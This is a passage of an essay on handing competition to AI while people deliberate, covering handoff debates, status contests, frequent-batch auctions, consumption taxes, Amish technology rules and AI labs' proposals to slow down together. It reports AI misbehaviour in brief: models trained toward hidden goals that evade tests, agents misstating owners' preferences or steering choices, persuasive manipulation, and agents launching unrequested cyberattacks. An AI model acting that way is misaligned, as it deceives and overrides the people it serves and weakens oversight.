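Suppose that each year there is some chance the AI turns against her and she loses everything, and that her only alternative to delegating is to review every decision. If her preference is linear, delegating is better on average as long as that chance is below about 7.6% a year, which adds up to a 54% risk over the decade. If she has the saturating preference *c*/(*c* + 10), the limit is only about 0.2% a year. People who care about rank have the strongest reason to use AI they don't trust. If she only wants to finish level with a rival who delegates at full speed, she should give up even the careful testing and accept almost any risk, because anything slower guarantees that she comes second.

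AI companies can't yet offer much assurance. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that developers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals. Companies can hardly use such tests to certify a risk of 0.2% a year.

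The owner also needs secure property, or someone could take her savings while she thinks. Robin Hanson compared humans among far more capable robots to retirees in a foreign country. Such retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care that the locals obey the law and respect their property.

A rival who can't take her resources may still try to change what she wants. His AI might write a thousand messages and send the one it predicts will influence her most. If her own AI can predict her reactions equally well, it can warn her. But good arguments change people's minds too, so her AI must also tell whether a message helps her think or misleads her. Dai warns in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that this may require solving metaphilosophy, the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning good, which could take decades.

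She could cut herself off from strangers, but then she would miss what they know. Christiano suggests that groups might deliberate separately for a long time before meeting again, or agree early on not to manipulate one another. He expects either to be messy and doesn't claim to have a clean solution.

### Which contests can people hand over?

Earning money is the easiest task to leave to AI, because a dollar buys the same amount whoever earned it. People can also leave military defence and commercial bargaining to AI if the strategy-stealing assumption is correct and much the same means serve almost any goal.

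Deliberating slowly is harder with goods in fixed supply, because a particular house, unlike savings, may not be available later. The house buyer's AI could buy the house now and resell it if he decides not to live there. If reselling costs 6 and he thinks there is an even chance that he will want the house, this costs him 3 on average, which may be a fair price for time to think. But if ten undecided people do the same, their AIs will bid against one another for a house that nobody has yet chosen to live in.

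People can win some kinds of status by proxy. The families of San Gimignano could have others build their towers, because people admired them for what they could afford. But a runner who sends a robot to a marathon hasn't entered the race. When people are admired for what they do themselves, they lose that admiration if they delegate the task, or at least once others find out.

Taste and conviction, like running, are hard to delegate. A collector known for her eye for pictures will get less credit if guests learn that an AI system chose them all. A campaigner's AI can raise money and write speeches, but it can't hold the conviction for him. Even with a perfect AI, someone who spends 30 years deciding what to believe will miss the admiration people often give to those who took an unpopular stand early.

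People can lose fulfilment as well as status by handing over an activity. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 289 American adults each considered nine of 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. They were less keen on automation when they expected it to reduce their personal fulfilment. Many wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say. That is close to the division Christiano has in mind, but the survey asked about tasks such as booking travel and managing money, and didn't involve competition with rivals.

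### What if deliberation is itself a contest?

Wei Dai doubted that people could neatly separate competition from deliberation. In a reply to Christiano, he argued that much human thought and speech is ultimately an attempt to look intelligent, loyal or rich, which helps people win status, allies, mates and jobs. If AI takes over the competition for these things, people may lose much of their motive to deliberate. Dai has since called morality and values "in large part a status game". He adds that people rarely discuss this because they would lose status by admitting that they hold a moral view to gain it.

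If people let AI compete for money on their behalf, they might also compete harder over opinions. AI can make its owner rich, but it can't make her admired for her own convictions, so she may put more effort into those. Someone who needs 20 years to reach a view would then lose status to people who have a striking view today. Dai compares beliefs to clothes, because people adopt beliefs partly for what they signal, so beliefs can drift at random, as fashions do.

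This seems to be a bigger problem for some questions than others. The patient has good reason to think carefully about her knee even if nobody is watching, since she will live with the result. Someone who considers how humanity should use distant galaxies gets almost no personal benefit from being right, but may win friends by sounding wise. Christiano particularly wants to protect slow thought about humanity's long-term future, and Dai's objection is strongest there.

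### Does competition keep beliefs sane?

Competition can also correct people's mistakes, and Christiano himself raises the problem that AI could prevent this. A community with very bad habits of reasoning would normally lose ground to people with more accurate beliefs. If its AI protected its share of resources regardless, the community could go on reasoning badly forever and use much of its wealth on projects that no one really likes.

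Dai goes further and suggests that people may have learned to reason as well as they do only because of competition. He argues that the intellectual standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without such pressure, intellectual standards might decline with nothing to restore them.

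Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for widespread, permanent decline. Dai acknowledged that he had no direct evidence of permanence, since nobody can see the far future, but said that standards were already slipping badly. Several people close to him, for example, had become certain that an American presidential election had been stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. This example only weakly supports his view that competition keeps people sane, because they reached that belief in a world with plenty of competition. It does show that people can hold a bad idea for some time without suffering much for it.

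Dai and Christiano also guessed how much of the future's potential value people will lose through bad deliberation. Dai thought it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed that people would lose about 10% to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little to reduce the second.

By Christiano's figures, shielding people from competition would therefore reduce the future's value by roughly 5%. It would be worth doing if competition would otherwise do more damage than that by distorting people's values. Dai's figure is harder to use this way because he didn't estimate how much of the loss competition would prevent.

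Christiano thinks that much of the avoidable loss would come from people locking in a poor view before they have thought enough, so he is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. He also suggests keeping safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. This would give badly run countries a reason to improve without the threat of war.

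### Can owners give instructions in time?

The owner's AI may need to know what she wants before she has made up her mind. One commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that in a strange enough situation, neither the owner nor the AI may know what she intends, and she would have to deliberate while the contest continues to find out. The commenter expected competition to keep creating such situations, since rivals gain by doing things their opponents haven't thought of.

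Even simple instructions leave gaps. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. The agent can't always fill these gaps by asking more questions. In some of the tests in *AcCoRD* (2026), users discover a preference only after the agent shows them relevant information.

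An agent can also make its owner's wishes sound firmer than they are. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of AI agents in negotiations, calls this "preference hardening". For example, a seller might tell her agent she would rather not deliver, and the agent might tell the buyer she can't. Someone who is still deliberating has mostly soft preferences, so this fault could make her lose deals she would have accepted.

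The owner could ask the AI to check with her whenever it is unsure. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions a day and checks ten of them with her. If the contest speeds up a hundredfold, it will check 1,000 a day, and answering would take her almost 17 hours at a minute each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests may start approving them without much thought.

A person could lose control to her AI even if she read each of its requests carefully. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If her AI chooses which three options to show her and how to describe them, it may have made most of the decision before she picks one.

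It is easier to let AI compete while people deliberate if the goal is wealth than if it is most other goals. "Make money legally and don't risk more than a tenth of it" will work as an instruction for a long time, whatever the AI's owners eventually want to buy. "Protect my country" may not, because the AI might have to choose between giving up an island and threatening a war. That choice depends on what its owners value most, which they are still working out.

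AI companies are an early example of the pressure to let AI set the aims as well. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at these companies still set the overall direction of research. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed all the experiments, and the only meaningful human contribution was choosing the direction. But Anthropic also found that Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for human input. In a 100-minute session, doubling the AI's working speed would save ten minutes, while removing the wait would save 80. As AI improves, companies have more to gain from removing people from the decisions they still make. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this.

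### Should AI do the deliberating too?

Writers on handing decisions to AI, often called "handoff", have begun to separate things that Christiano's plan treats differently. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when an AI could ruin them if it chose to, and they hand over decisions when the AI in effect makes the choices, even if a human formally approves them. For example, a child king with a trusted vizier still rules by law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict what the kingdom will do.

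In these terms, Christiano's owner hands over a lot of trust but keeps the most important decisions. Kokotajlo expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI to hand over trust too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand over decisions too late, when human involvement mostly slows things down. If he is right about trust, many people will put AI in charge of competing for them before it is safe.

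In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions to AI. The essay argues that AI could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and quick enough to handle very rapid change. It would first require AI to pass tests of alignment and philosophical ability, have stable preferences but remain willing to change its mind for good reasons, and prove itself on smaller decisions such as running a company.

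Letting the AI work out what is worth wanting would largely solve the problem of giving it instructions. It would also give up much of what Christiano hoped to protect, which was people's time and safety to grow and change in ways they chose themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies to such worries with a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. That might satisfy people who care mostly about life near Earth, but it wouldn't help the house buyer, who would still have to compete with his neighbours for the best house in the street.

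Bentham's Bulldog argues against letting people keep a veto over AI decisions, comparing it to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The comparison works well for questions with a known standard of success, as in chess, where players agree on what counts as winning. But people disagree about what makes a life or a society good, and some value making the choice themselves.

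Several readers objected in the comments on Forethought's site. One argued that whoever can rewrite the AI's mind could capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog answered that an AI controlled by a company or state presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for people to hand over power and then alter it. The essay's safeguard is to require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan. This makes such a scheme harder, but there are still only a few companies to corrupt. Another reader pointed out that nobody has good enough data on what billions of people value for AI to work out a fair compromise.

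It is also unclear whether AI will be good at philosophy. Dai has warned for years that it may fall behind in philosophy because it learns best where feedback is quick and easy to get. Its ability to persuade people of bad ideas might then improve faster than its ability to find good ones. He would prefer to pause AI development now and work on this problem. But he has also suggested that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers don't have to wait for experimental results. A sequel to the essay, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues that developers could make AI competent at it. They may have to try even if people still make the big decisions, because, as Carlsmith observes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, AI will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for it.

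People might also want their decisions back. The post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return power if they concluded that the handover was a mistake, so people shouldn't dismantle their own institutions. It also predicts that people will be busy after a handover, partly because AI systems will keep asking them about their values. A commenter replied that this wouldn't preserve people's judgement. Someone who only reviews proposals gets no practice devising a plan and carrying it out under pressure, and can still sound competent long after losing the ability. Christiano's slow deliberators face the same danger if they spend decades thinking about ends while AI handles all the means.

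### Making a deal before anyone has won

Deliberating slowly can also make rivals miss a deal that both would have accepted earlier, and AI can't prevent this by competing well. Suppose two equally matched rivals plan to discuss how to share 100 units, but by the time they are ready, one of their systems will have won 90 and the other 10. If each rival values *c* units at *c*/(*c* + 10), the winner's share is worth 0.9 to it and the loser's 0.5, an average of 0.7. An even split would be worth 0.83 to each. Both would therefore accept an even split before knowing who will win, but the winner would lose by agreeing to it afterwards.

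Christiano suggests that the rivals could quickly make a minimal agreement, for example not to look at the result until they have settled on a fuller one. He originally imagined that people might have ten years or more to deliberate, perhaps a generation, but later said that this might not be realistic. His best guess, which he didn't think especially likely, was that many people would take years or decades to decide what to do with their share, and that earlier agreements would keep them from losing too much by being slow. People would have to make those agreements quickly, before they had finished deliberating.

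## Which rules lower the penalty for everyone at once?

The house seller could solve the buyer's problem by setting a deadline. If she opens all the offers together at noon on Friday, a buyer who takes a night to think about his offer has the same chance as one whose AI system bids within minutes. The buyer can't solve the problem alone, because without a deadline the house goes to someone else while he waits.

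### How a limit can keep everyone in the same order

The rulers of San Gimignano eventually tried a limit of their own. They forbade private towers taller than the one on the palace of the podestà, the town's chief magistrate. Suppose three families plan towers of 72, 60 and 48 metres, and care only about whose is tallest:

| Height in metres | Family A | Family B | Family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 72 | 60 | 48 |
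| Only A builds a quarter lower | 54 | 60 | 48 |
| Everyone builds a quarter lower | 54 | 45 | 36 |
| Nobody may build above 50 metres | 50 | 50 | 48 |

If every family builds a quarter lower, their order stays the same and together they save 45 metres of masonry. If only A does this, it drops to second place. The 50-metre cap also saves masonry, but A loses its lead, which gives it a reason to oppose the cap. Families may also compete in another way. According to local tradition, the Salvucci family responded to the real height limit by building two towers.

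A ban on delegation would do the same for the two rivals in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, who would get 25 each instead of 15. Rules can also work without a ban, by removing the advantage of being first or by making each step in the contest more expensive.

### Auctions that make a tiny head start worthless

On stock exchanges, a lead of a few millionths of a second can decide who makes money. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and then a price change in Chicago makes the share worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while five others try to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so if all six firms are equally fast, one of the five buys at the old price five times out of six. Traders call this sniping. Firms that post offers protect themselves by setting slightly worse prices for everyone.

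All six firms saw the same news, so the winner has discovered nothing. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchanges. As long as the first message to arrive wins, each firm gains by being slightly faster than the rest, however fast they all are. Firms have therefore paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

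These races were hard to measure because ordinary market records leave out the losers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived later, but the exchange's computers processed it first because of random delays.

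An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of them, largely at the expense of slower traders. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, which is about 50p on a £10,000 trade. Extrapolating from London in 2015, they put the total at stake in the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. That is the amount firms compete to win rather than what they spend competing, though Tullock's model suggests that evenly matched rivals could spend most of it.

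Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold auctions at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in each interval and set a single price for all trades. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval. Even then, firms competing for the underpriced share would have to outbid each other, pushing its price towards £10.02. The seller would get most of the gain that now goes to the fastest buyer.

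This would save firms much of the cost of the race, but a tenth of a second doesn't give anyone time to think. People who want to review each decision need a much longer interval, like the seller's noon deadline or the hour in which customers' agents could collect quotes from contractors. But longer intervals also make people wait when they need to trade urgently.

Exchanges may not want to make the change themselves. According to a summary of a talk by Budish, published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an investment firm, modern exchanges earn their money from data and speed rather than trading fees. An exchange that makes speed worthless gives up part of that income. Regulators could require every exchange to change at once, but in 2021 they had not broadly agreed on what to do.

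### Long hours as proof of commitment

In *Rat Race Redux* (1996), Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor studied associates, the junior lawyers at large firms who hope to become partners. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants new partners who will work very hard. Firms can't directly see how willing an associate is to do that, so they look at how many hours the associate bills to clients. Associates then work longer than they would like to look committed.

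For example, suppose any associate values becoming a partner at 60. A keen associate values an hour of free time each week at 2, and a reluctant one values it at 4. If the firm promotes everyone who works 10 extra hours a week, even reluctant associates will do it, because they give up free time worth only 40 to them. It stops being worthwhile for them only at 15 hours. Keen associates therefore have to work 15 extra hours, giving up 30 each, just to show that they are keen. If one goes home early to save the 30, the partners assume she is reluctant and she loses a promotion worth 60.

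Landers and colleagues found evidence of this kind of overwork in data they collected from two large firms. Two firms are too few to show how common it is in the profession, and clients do need some of the long hours. But the study is useful because it finds a contest that leads to overwork among people who may have no interest in outranking their colleagues for its own sake.

A limit on hours has a disadvantage that the tower limit doesn't. If the firm allows at most 10 extra hours, reluctant associates can match the keen ones, and the partners can no longer tell them apart. The partners might then start judging associates by something just as wasteful, such as how quickly they answer emails at night.

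A charge on extra hours would still let the firm tell keen associates from reluctant ones. If the charge were 1 per hour, reluctant associates would stop at 12 extra hours instead of 15, so keen associates would have to work only 12. Those hours would cost each keen associate 24 in effort and 12 in charges. The total of 36 is more than the original 30, but the firm could return the charges to associates in equal shares, and the three hours saved would be a real gain.

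Equitable Growth's *Overworked America* (2016) identifies the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 as the only US federal law on work schedules. The act generally requires employers to pay time and a half beyond 40 hours a week, which gives all of them a reason to ask for fewer hours. But the overtime rule exempts lawyers, so it doesn't affect the associates' contest.

AI could change what partners can infer from an associate's long hours. An associate who checks an AI system's draft line by line may bill more hours than one who sends it straight to the client. Her restraint could help her while partners reward hours, but it will hurt her if clients refuse to pay for the checking or partners start to count finished cases instead.

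### A tax on spending

Frank wants a similar charge on consumption. A family would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference, minus a large allowance. In an example in Democracy Journal's *What's Next?*, a family of four earns $50,000, saves $5,000 and has an allowance of $30,000. This leaves $15,000 of taxable spending. At 10%, the family owes $1,500, about half of what it would have paid in income tax at the time. The rate would rise with spending and be much higher for the biggest spenders.

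Suppose rich families pay a 100% tax on the last part of their spending, so each extra dollar they spend costs them another dollar in tax. Two neighbouring families have each set aside $200,000 to extend their houses. Each now spends $100,000 on its extension and pays $100,000 in tax. The extensions are half as large as they would be without the tax, but neither family falls behind the other, and the government has $200,000 for other purposes.

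The families may still miss the space. In the Costa Rican surveys, housing had a γ of 0.56, which implies that a family loses 50% of its satisfaction from housing if its house halves in value while its neighbours' houses stay the same. If every house halves in value, the family loses 26%. The tax is therefore worthwhile only if what people get in return makes up for the remaining loss.

In principle, the government could tax each good according to how much one person's purchase harms others. Frank argues in Cornell Alumni Magazine that nobody has the detailed information to do this, and that a steep tax on total spending would work almost as well. Weddings are one of his examples of waste. In an article for FEPS, a European think tank, he argues that spending more on them doesn't seem to make couples happier and even appears to make divorce more likely. But couples who can afford expensive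 weddings may differ in other ways, so the link with divorce doesn't show what would happen if they all spent less.

The tax would weaken one reason to delegate to AI. If delegation earns a rich family another $100,000, the family can buy only $50,000 worth of extra goods at a 100% tax rate. But Frank's tax exempts savings. In the earlier example of unequal growth, neither person would pay any tax if both saved everything they earned. A consumption tax can therefore slow competition over houses and cars without limiting competition for wealth and the influence over the future that comes with it.

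### Envy, mistakes and evasion

Many people think governments shouldn't protect anyone from envy. Nobody proposes taxing a happy marriage because a neighbour resents it, for example. A critique published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes Frank's testimony to Congress that higher taxes would be good for the high spenders themselves, and describes his case as resting on "a very slender reed".

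Frank's best reply is that much of the harm doesn't involve envy, as with families who compete for houses near good schools. The objection is stronger when people lose only the pleasure of being ahead. A government could reasonably decide to ignore that loss, and would then want a lower tax than Frank does.

Another difficulty is that a broad tax also falls on spending that helps other people. In *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, McClure and Lee (2024) follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities. Rich buyers of the first mobile phones, for instance, helped pay for the cheap ones that came later. If a tax discourages the first buyers, slow people may have to wait longer for discoveries that lower the penalty for being slow.

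Critics also doubt that rank matters enough to justify the tax. Bates (2012) reports a rough calculation that a poor person in a rich country is about 60% more likely to be satisfied with life than a rich person in a poor country, so rank can't be all that matters. Bates still accepts that some competition for rank may be wasteful. Frank's argument requires only that rank matter more for some things than others. The surveys support this, but the differences they find between goods are often small.

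People would also try to disguise their spending. A company could buy its owner a holiday home and call it an office, or a rich family could shop abroad. But some forms of evasion might become harder. *A Progressive Consumption Tax* describes a version in which people deduct the savings they put into special accounts. If they then pay tax on what they take out to spend, the tax office wouldn't need to work out how much their investments gained each year, or to tax company profits and capital gains separately.

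Housing remains hard to tax because a house is both something to live in and an investment. If the whole price counts as savings, people can compete for the best house in the street without paying any tax. If it counts as spending, a family could owe a huge sum in the year it moves. The government could spread the tax over the years the family lives there, but it would then need to estimate what the house was worth to its owners each year.

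Even a tax that nobody evades may not help the slow buyer get the house. If it lowers every bid by the same proportion, the same person wins, paying less to the seller and more to the government. Anyone who bids late still loses, so the noon deadline would help the slow buyer more than the tax would.

### Can markets break up status contests?

Frank wants governments to reduce the waste from competition for rank, but Vlad Tarko thinks markets already do much of this. *Polycentric status contests* (Tarko, 2026) models how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good rises. In the model, markets tend to split the most harmful kinds of positional goods into competing hierarchies, and some positional goods disappear. Damaging status contests also tend to become prestige contests, which do more good. Tarko argues that governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy.

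If everyone wants to win the same music prize, somebody can ease the competition by starting another one. A government that reserves its best jobs for graduates of one university increases competition, because people who would have been happy elsewhere have to compete for places there.

Tullock's formula gives an idea of what splitting a contest could achieve. If 100 equal rivals compete for a first place worth 100, they spend 99 in total and each gains 0.01 on average. If they split into ten groups of ten, and first place in a group is still worth 100, each gains 1 on average. They spend 900 in total, far more than before, but there are now ten first places. If first place in a group is worth only 10, they spend 90 in total and each gains 0.1 on average. People are better off in both cases, but total spending falls only if first place is worth less.

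Winning in a small group matters more when people don't compare themselves with outsiders. An essay from the Cato Institute gives the example of a star high school quarterback in a football-loving Texas town. Professional players are better, richer and more famous, but he never meets them, so they don't spoil his pleasure. Frank also thinks people compare themselves mostly with those nearby. He disagrees with the essay more about whether people can easily leave a contest they are losing than about how they experience rank.

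Splitting a contest can also move its costs onto other people. Sanesi (2026) models a society in which the middle class competes with the poor in one place and with the rich in another. Suppose a middle-class family can spend 20 on status, and the amount it needs to stay ahead of poorer families rises from 5 to 12. It then has 8 left to compete with the rich instead of 15, so rich families can spend less to stay ahead.

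Not every contest needs breaking up or taxing. The economist Roger Congleton argues that some status games benefit people who aren't playing, as Henderson explains in *Some status games are worth playing*. For example, authors who compete for prizes may write better books. A tax on display might help if it pushed people towards contests like these, but limiting how hard authors could work would not help.

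Tarko's argument is most convincing when people want rank for its own sake, since a musician who can't win one prize can look for another. It is less convincing when a person or country needs something that competing elsewhere can't provide, such as a home near work or security against a hostile army on the border.

### Why the Amish decide about technology together

The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people living mainly in the United States, have built a separate hierarchy with its own limits. Each church district of a few dozen families has rules, called the Ordnung, for dress, transport and machinery. Members usually review these rules twice a year, before communion. When a new technology appears, they consider its effect on the community as well as its usefulness.

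Amish rules on technology can look odd to outsiders. Many districts forbid telephones in the home but let several families share one in a shed outside. Members may ride in other people's cars but not own one. In many places, a farmer may use a tractor engine to power machines at the barn but has to work the fields with horses.

An Amish farmer who ploughs with horses has neighbours who do the same. He isn't poor or backward by their standards, and none of them can use a tractor to farm five times as much land and outbid him for the next field. A farmer who gave up his tractor in an ordinary district would face these disadvantages alone. Amish rules on plain dress and similar buggies also leave families fewer ways to show off their wealth.

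Amish rules can limit comparison within the community, but they don't bind people outside the church. The Amish still have to pay the market price for land, and richer buyers can outbid them. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, expensive farmland has helped push many Amish families into carpentry, building and other trades.

Amish children normally leave school after eighth grade, at about 14. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't force Amish parents to send their children for longer. Within the community, nobody loses a job to a neighbour with a degree. But a young person who leaves the community has to compete with people who have had four or eight more years of school.

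The Amish also refuse military service. They can do so safely because other people defend their country, so their example is of little help to a state that fears its neighbours.

Amish districts can enforce their rules because everyone can see a car in the yard. Members who break the promises they made at baptism may face shunning, in which others limit their dealings with them. Most children raised in the community choose to join, though fear of losing touch with family may influence some of them. A group that tried to limit AI in the same way would find it harder, because someone using AI on a phone is easier to miss than a car or a tractor.

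### AI developers who will slow down if others do

The companies that build AI face the same problem as the people who use it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but it doesn't call for an immediate one.

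In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

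Amodei divided his plan into three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever others did. The second step depends on rivals in the same industry, and the third on rival governments. Some agreements between companies would also need government support because of legal obstacles such as competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less.

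In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and set itself a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so the company is willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too.

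Suppose two companies each build four generations of models, and one waits 75 days before using each new model to build the next. It falls 300 days behind if the other company doesn't wait, but they stay level if both do. If the wait is only 14 days, a company that waits alone falls 56 days behind, which may be about as much delay as it can tolerate.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to pass each limit only after showing they have enough safeguards. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

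Amodei's waiting period resembles the rule that makes every tower a quarter lower, because it slows everyone and keeps them in the same order. OpenAI's limits are more like the 50-metre cap, because the leading company reaches a limit first and must stop until it shows that its safeguards are good enough, while others catch up. Companies that are behind may therefore prefer limits like OpenAI's, while leaders may prefer a waiting period.

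These companies, unlike the builders of towers, are competing to make something that could be very useful to other people. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A joint slowdown could save the companies from a dangerous race, but some patients could die because cures came later. Its value therefore depends on how much safer the extra time makes AI.

### How much of the race is about rank?

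A company with the best model can win customers from the others, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A law that delayed every company selling to the same customers could remove much of the commercial penalty for going slowly, even if it applied in only one large market, because each company could keep roughly its share of those customers.

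Security pressure differs from commercial pressure because the feared rival is abroad. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* treats AI development as both a national and a commercial concern. Anthropic, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, warns that Chinese firms could catch up with or overtake American ones if the United States doesn't stop them from getting advanced computing power. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. An American law that slows only American companies would reduce the commercial pressure between them but increase this danger.

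Pure rank is the hardest part to measure. Researchers and executives may want to be first so that people remember them, but companies have little reason to admit it. One test would be to ask whether a company would accept second place if its income and its country's safety were guaranteed, since a company that still refused would be racing for rank.

Reputation can also encourage restraint. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is the kind of contest for prestige that Tarko hopes for, since others benefit when companies compete to look responsible. But Amodei has an interest in describing his company this way, and rivals may copy only the practices that recruits can see.

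### What rivals would need to check

A waiting period is easy to break in secret. Customers notice when a company releases a model, but they can't see whether its researchers have already spent two months using it to build the next one. Inspectors would have to know when training ended, which systems the researchers use and what those systems do. Amodei therefore considers evaluators inside companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If the evaluators check the records only once a month, a company could gain almost a month before anyone noticed.

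Limits on capability would require a measure that all companies share. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means roughly that the model is as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Every company would have to test its models on the same text, and none could have trained its models on it. Inspectors would also have to check that companies weren't hiding their strongest models. Even then, a model could become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example if it were given better tools.

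Agreements between countries would be even harder to check. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and cites Pause AI, a campaign group that wants a treaty China would also sign. It expects safety advocates to ask next for outside audits and a way to verify where advanced chips are. A chip's location doesn't show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would also need evidence of what it is doing. Governments may be reluctant to give foreign inspectors that access because it could expose secrets. Even perfect inspections wouldn't ease countries' worries about relative gains.

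Rivals also need to know what will happen to anyone who cheats. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify this, who would check for cheating, or where the first limit should be. Suppose skipping a 75-day wait is worth $10 million a day to a company, or $750 million in total. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average.
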